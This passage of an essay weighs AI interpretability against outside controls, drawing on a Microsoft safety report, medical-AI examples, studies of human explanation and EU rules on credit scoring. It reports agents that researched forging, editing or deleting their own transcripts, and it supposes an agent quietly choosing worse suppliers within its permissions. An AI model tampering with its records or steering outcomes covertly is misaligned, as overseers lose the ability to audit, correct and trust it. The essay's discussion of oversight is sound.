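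Microsoft's report *AI Safety Can't Wait* (8 December 2026) relies less on what models write. It proposes that every agent have an identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce these limits and keep records that others can verify independently. For the systems that could do the most damage, an external "safety brake" would pause, isolate or shut down an agent that acted without authorisation. These measures provide substitute evidence or a way to intervene, and none of them requires anyone to understand the agent's concepts.

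The report still treats understanding as important. According to Baronchelli, it argues that developers should be able to monitor advanced agents before giving them more autonomy in AI research and development. It also calls for independent evidence of what agents do, since a model's statements may not match its actions. The report notes that agents in the July attack on Hugging Face had researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts. Even a legible transcript is of little use if the agent can rewrite it, so preventing agents from altering their records may be more urgent than making those records easier to read.

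Even when people can stop an AI system and have a record of its actions, someone must still decide when to stop it. If an agent is about to delete a company's only copy of a file, outside controls can block it because deleting the file is clearly beyond its permissions. But if the agent chooses slightly worse suppliers every week, each purchase is within its permissions, and an overseer may need to understand its reasons to notice the problem.

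The code and the report also differ in who would enforce them. Microsoft would judge for itself whether its models obey the code. Under the report's proposals, governments would require testing of the most advanced models before release, and the report accompanied a warning that "the AI sector will not save itself" (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*). In the blog post that introduced the report, *AI safety can't wait* (2026), Microsoft's president Brad Smith cited experts who fear that frontier models' capabilities may soon outpace effective human oversight. If those experts are right, a company's assurance that it understands its own models is weak evidence, and outsiders need some way to check that claim.

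### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Some critics think rules that require understandable systems focus on the wrong property. In a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also relied on treatments that made sense in theory and then failed in trials. London concludes that medical AI systems should have to be shown to be accurate and reliable for a specific task, and that demanding explanations at the expense of accuracy could harm patients.

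This is a strong argument against requiring every medical system to use concepts people can understand. The argument holds because doctors and patients understand what a drug is supposed to do. A trial of aspirin measures pain or fever, which are human concepts, and a patient who wants her headache to stop is no worse off if nobody knows how the drug works. Similarly, people who accept a machine-checked proof still have to understand the theorem.

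A test can also go wrong because it measures something slightly different from what people want to know. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes an earlier project that used patients' records to predict who would die of pneumonia. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.

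Doctors could see the problem because the rule used words they knew. A neural network trained on the same records predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that nobody would notice. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, since those records would contain the same pattern.

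London's position is compatible with this case. The test showed that the network could predict deaths among patients who received the usual treatment, but not that it could decide who needed treatment. A trial of the second task would in principle have exposed the error, though perhaps only after patients had died. Article 13 might also help, if a provider's instructions stated clearly that the score predicts a patient's risk under the usual care. A doctor who knew this would interpret "low risk" correctly without knowing anything else about the network. But someone first has to notice that the two tasks differ, and here people noticed because they could read the rule.

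### Do people explain themselves any better?

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues raise a different objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, also from 2019. They argue that demanding a full account of a machine's workings holds it to a standard that no person meets. People accept a judge's reasons in terms of what she believed and wanted, without asking her to describe the activity of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues say that explanations of a machine's decisions should likewise give practical reasons.

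Human explanations are also less accurate than they seem, sometimes so inaccurate that critics would call an automated scorer with the same flaw a black box. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers picked the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No shopper spontaneously mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had played any part when the researchers suggested it.

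The EU court's ruling mostly meets the test that Zerilli and colleagues set. The ruling requires an explanation of the procedure and principles in terms a customer can follow, roughly what she might expect from a bank manager. Their objection applies more strongly to Microsoft's line about understanding, if that line covers everything inside a model.

One reply is that people can get more out of a human explanation because they share concepts with the person who gives it. The shoppers' reasons were inaccurate, but a listener could still understand them. If a bank manager tells the nurse that she has moved too often, she has a fairly good idea of what this covers. She can ask whether moves for work count, and the manager can reconsider. If a network has grouped her with other customers for a reason that nobody can name, "you moved too often" may be only a rough translation of that reason,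 and she may misunderstand what it covers.

Giving a reason can also commit a person to following it in later cases. If the manager says that moves for work do not count, the next applicant can hold him to that, even if something else influenced his first decision. A machine's explanation commits no one unless the company agrees to stand by it. A law could require the company to do so. If it told a customer that 45 months at her address would have been enough, it would then have to accept her once she had lived there that long, other things being equal.

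The reply about questioning is becoming weaker, because language models can also answer follow-up questions in familiar words. Their answers may not reflect what determined the decision, but the same was true of the shoppers' answers. Machines are also easier to test, because a company can rerun a scorer with one change to the data, whereas a manager who reconsiders an application remembers the first decision. It therefore seems fair to expect companies to run such tests on their machines, even though nobody could expect the same of a person.

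Scale is another reason to treat managers and scoring systems differently. A manager with an odd dislike of people who move house may affect a few hundred applicants, who can try another bank. If most banks buy scores from the same company, an applicant it scores wrongly will face the same mistake at most of them. This justifies stricter checks on the scoring system, but those checks need not be more detailed explanations to each customer.

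### Is interpretability the right aim?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as showing that a decision was justified or preventing discrimination. In her view, treating a lack of interpretability as the problem rules out other solutions too early. She recommends discussing those goals directly.

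The first part of the criticism applies to Microsoft's line, which does not specify who has to understand a system or how well. It has less force against the EU rules. Article 13 specifies that the deployer must understand the system well enough to use its output appropriately, and the EU court based its requirements for an explanation on the customer's need to contest a decision. Courts and regulators can ask whether a system serves these purposes without agreeing on a general definition.

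The second part is right about many of the checks that a regulator might make. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a scorer treats two districts equally. It could compare how many reliable customers the scorer rejects in each. A company doesn't normally learn whether the people it rejected would have paid, but it could find out by giving contracts to a random sample of them. At €10 a month, 200 contracts would cost at most €6,000 over three months, even if no customer paid. If 60% of the sample in one district paid their bills and only 20% in the other did, the regulator would have good evidence that the scorer was too strict in the first, without needing to understand any of the scorer's concepts.

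Such an audit covers groups, but the customer wants to know about her own case. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them to look after their own interests, both by adapting to the rules that others apply to them and by getting mistakes corrected. A person can't challenge a reason she doesn't understand, even if an expert assures her that the system is accurate on average. The nurse needs a reason she can answer with facts about her own life, because the scorer may pass the audit in both districts and still have the wrong date for her last move.
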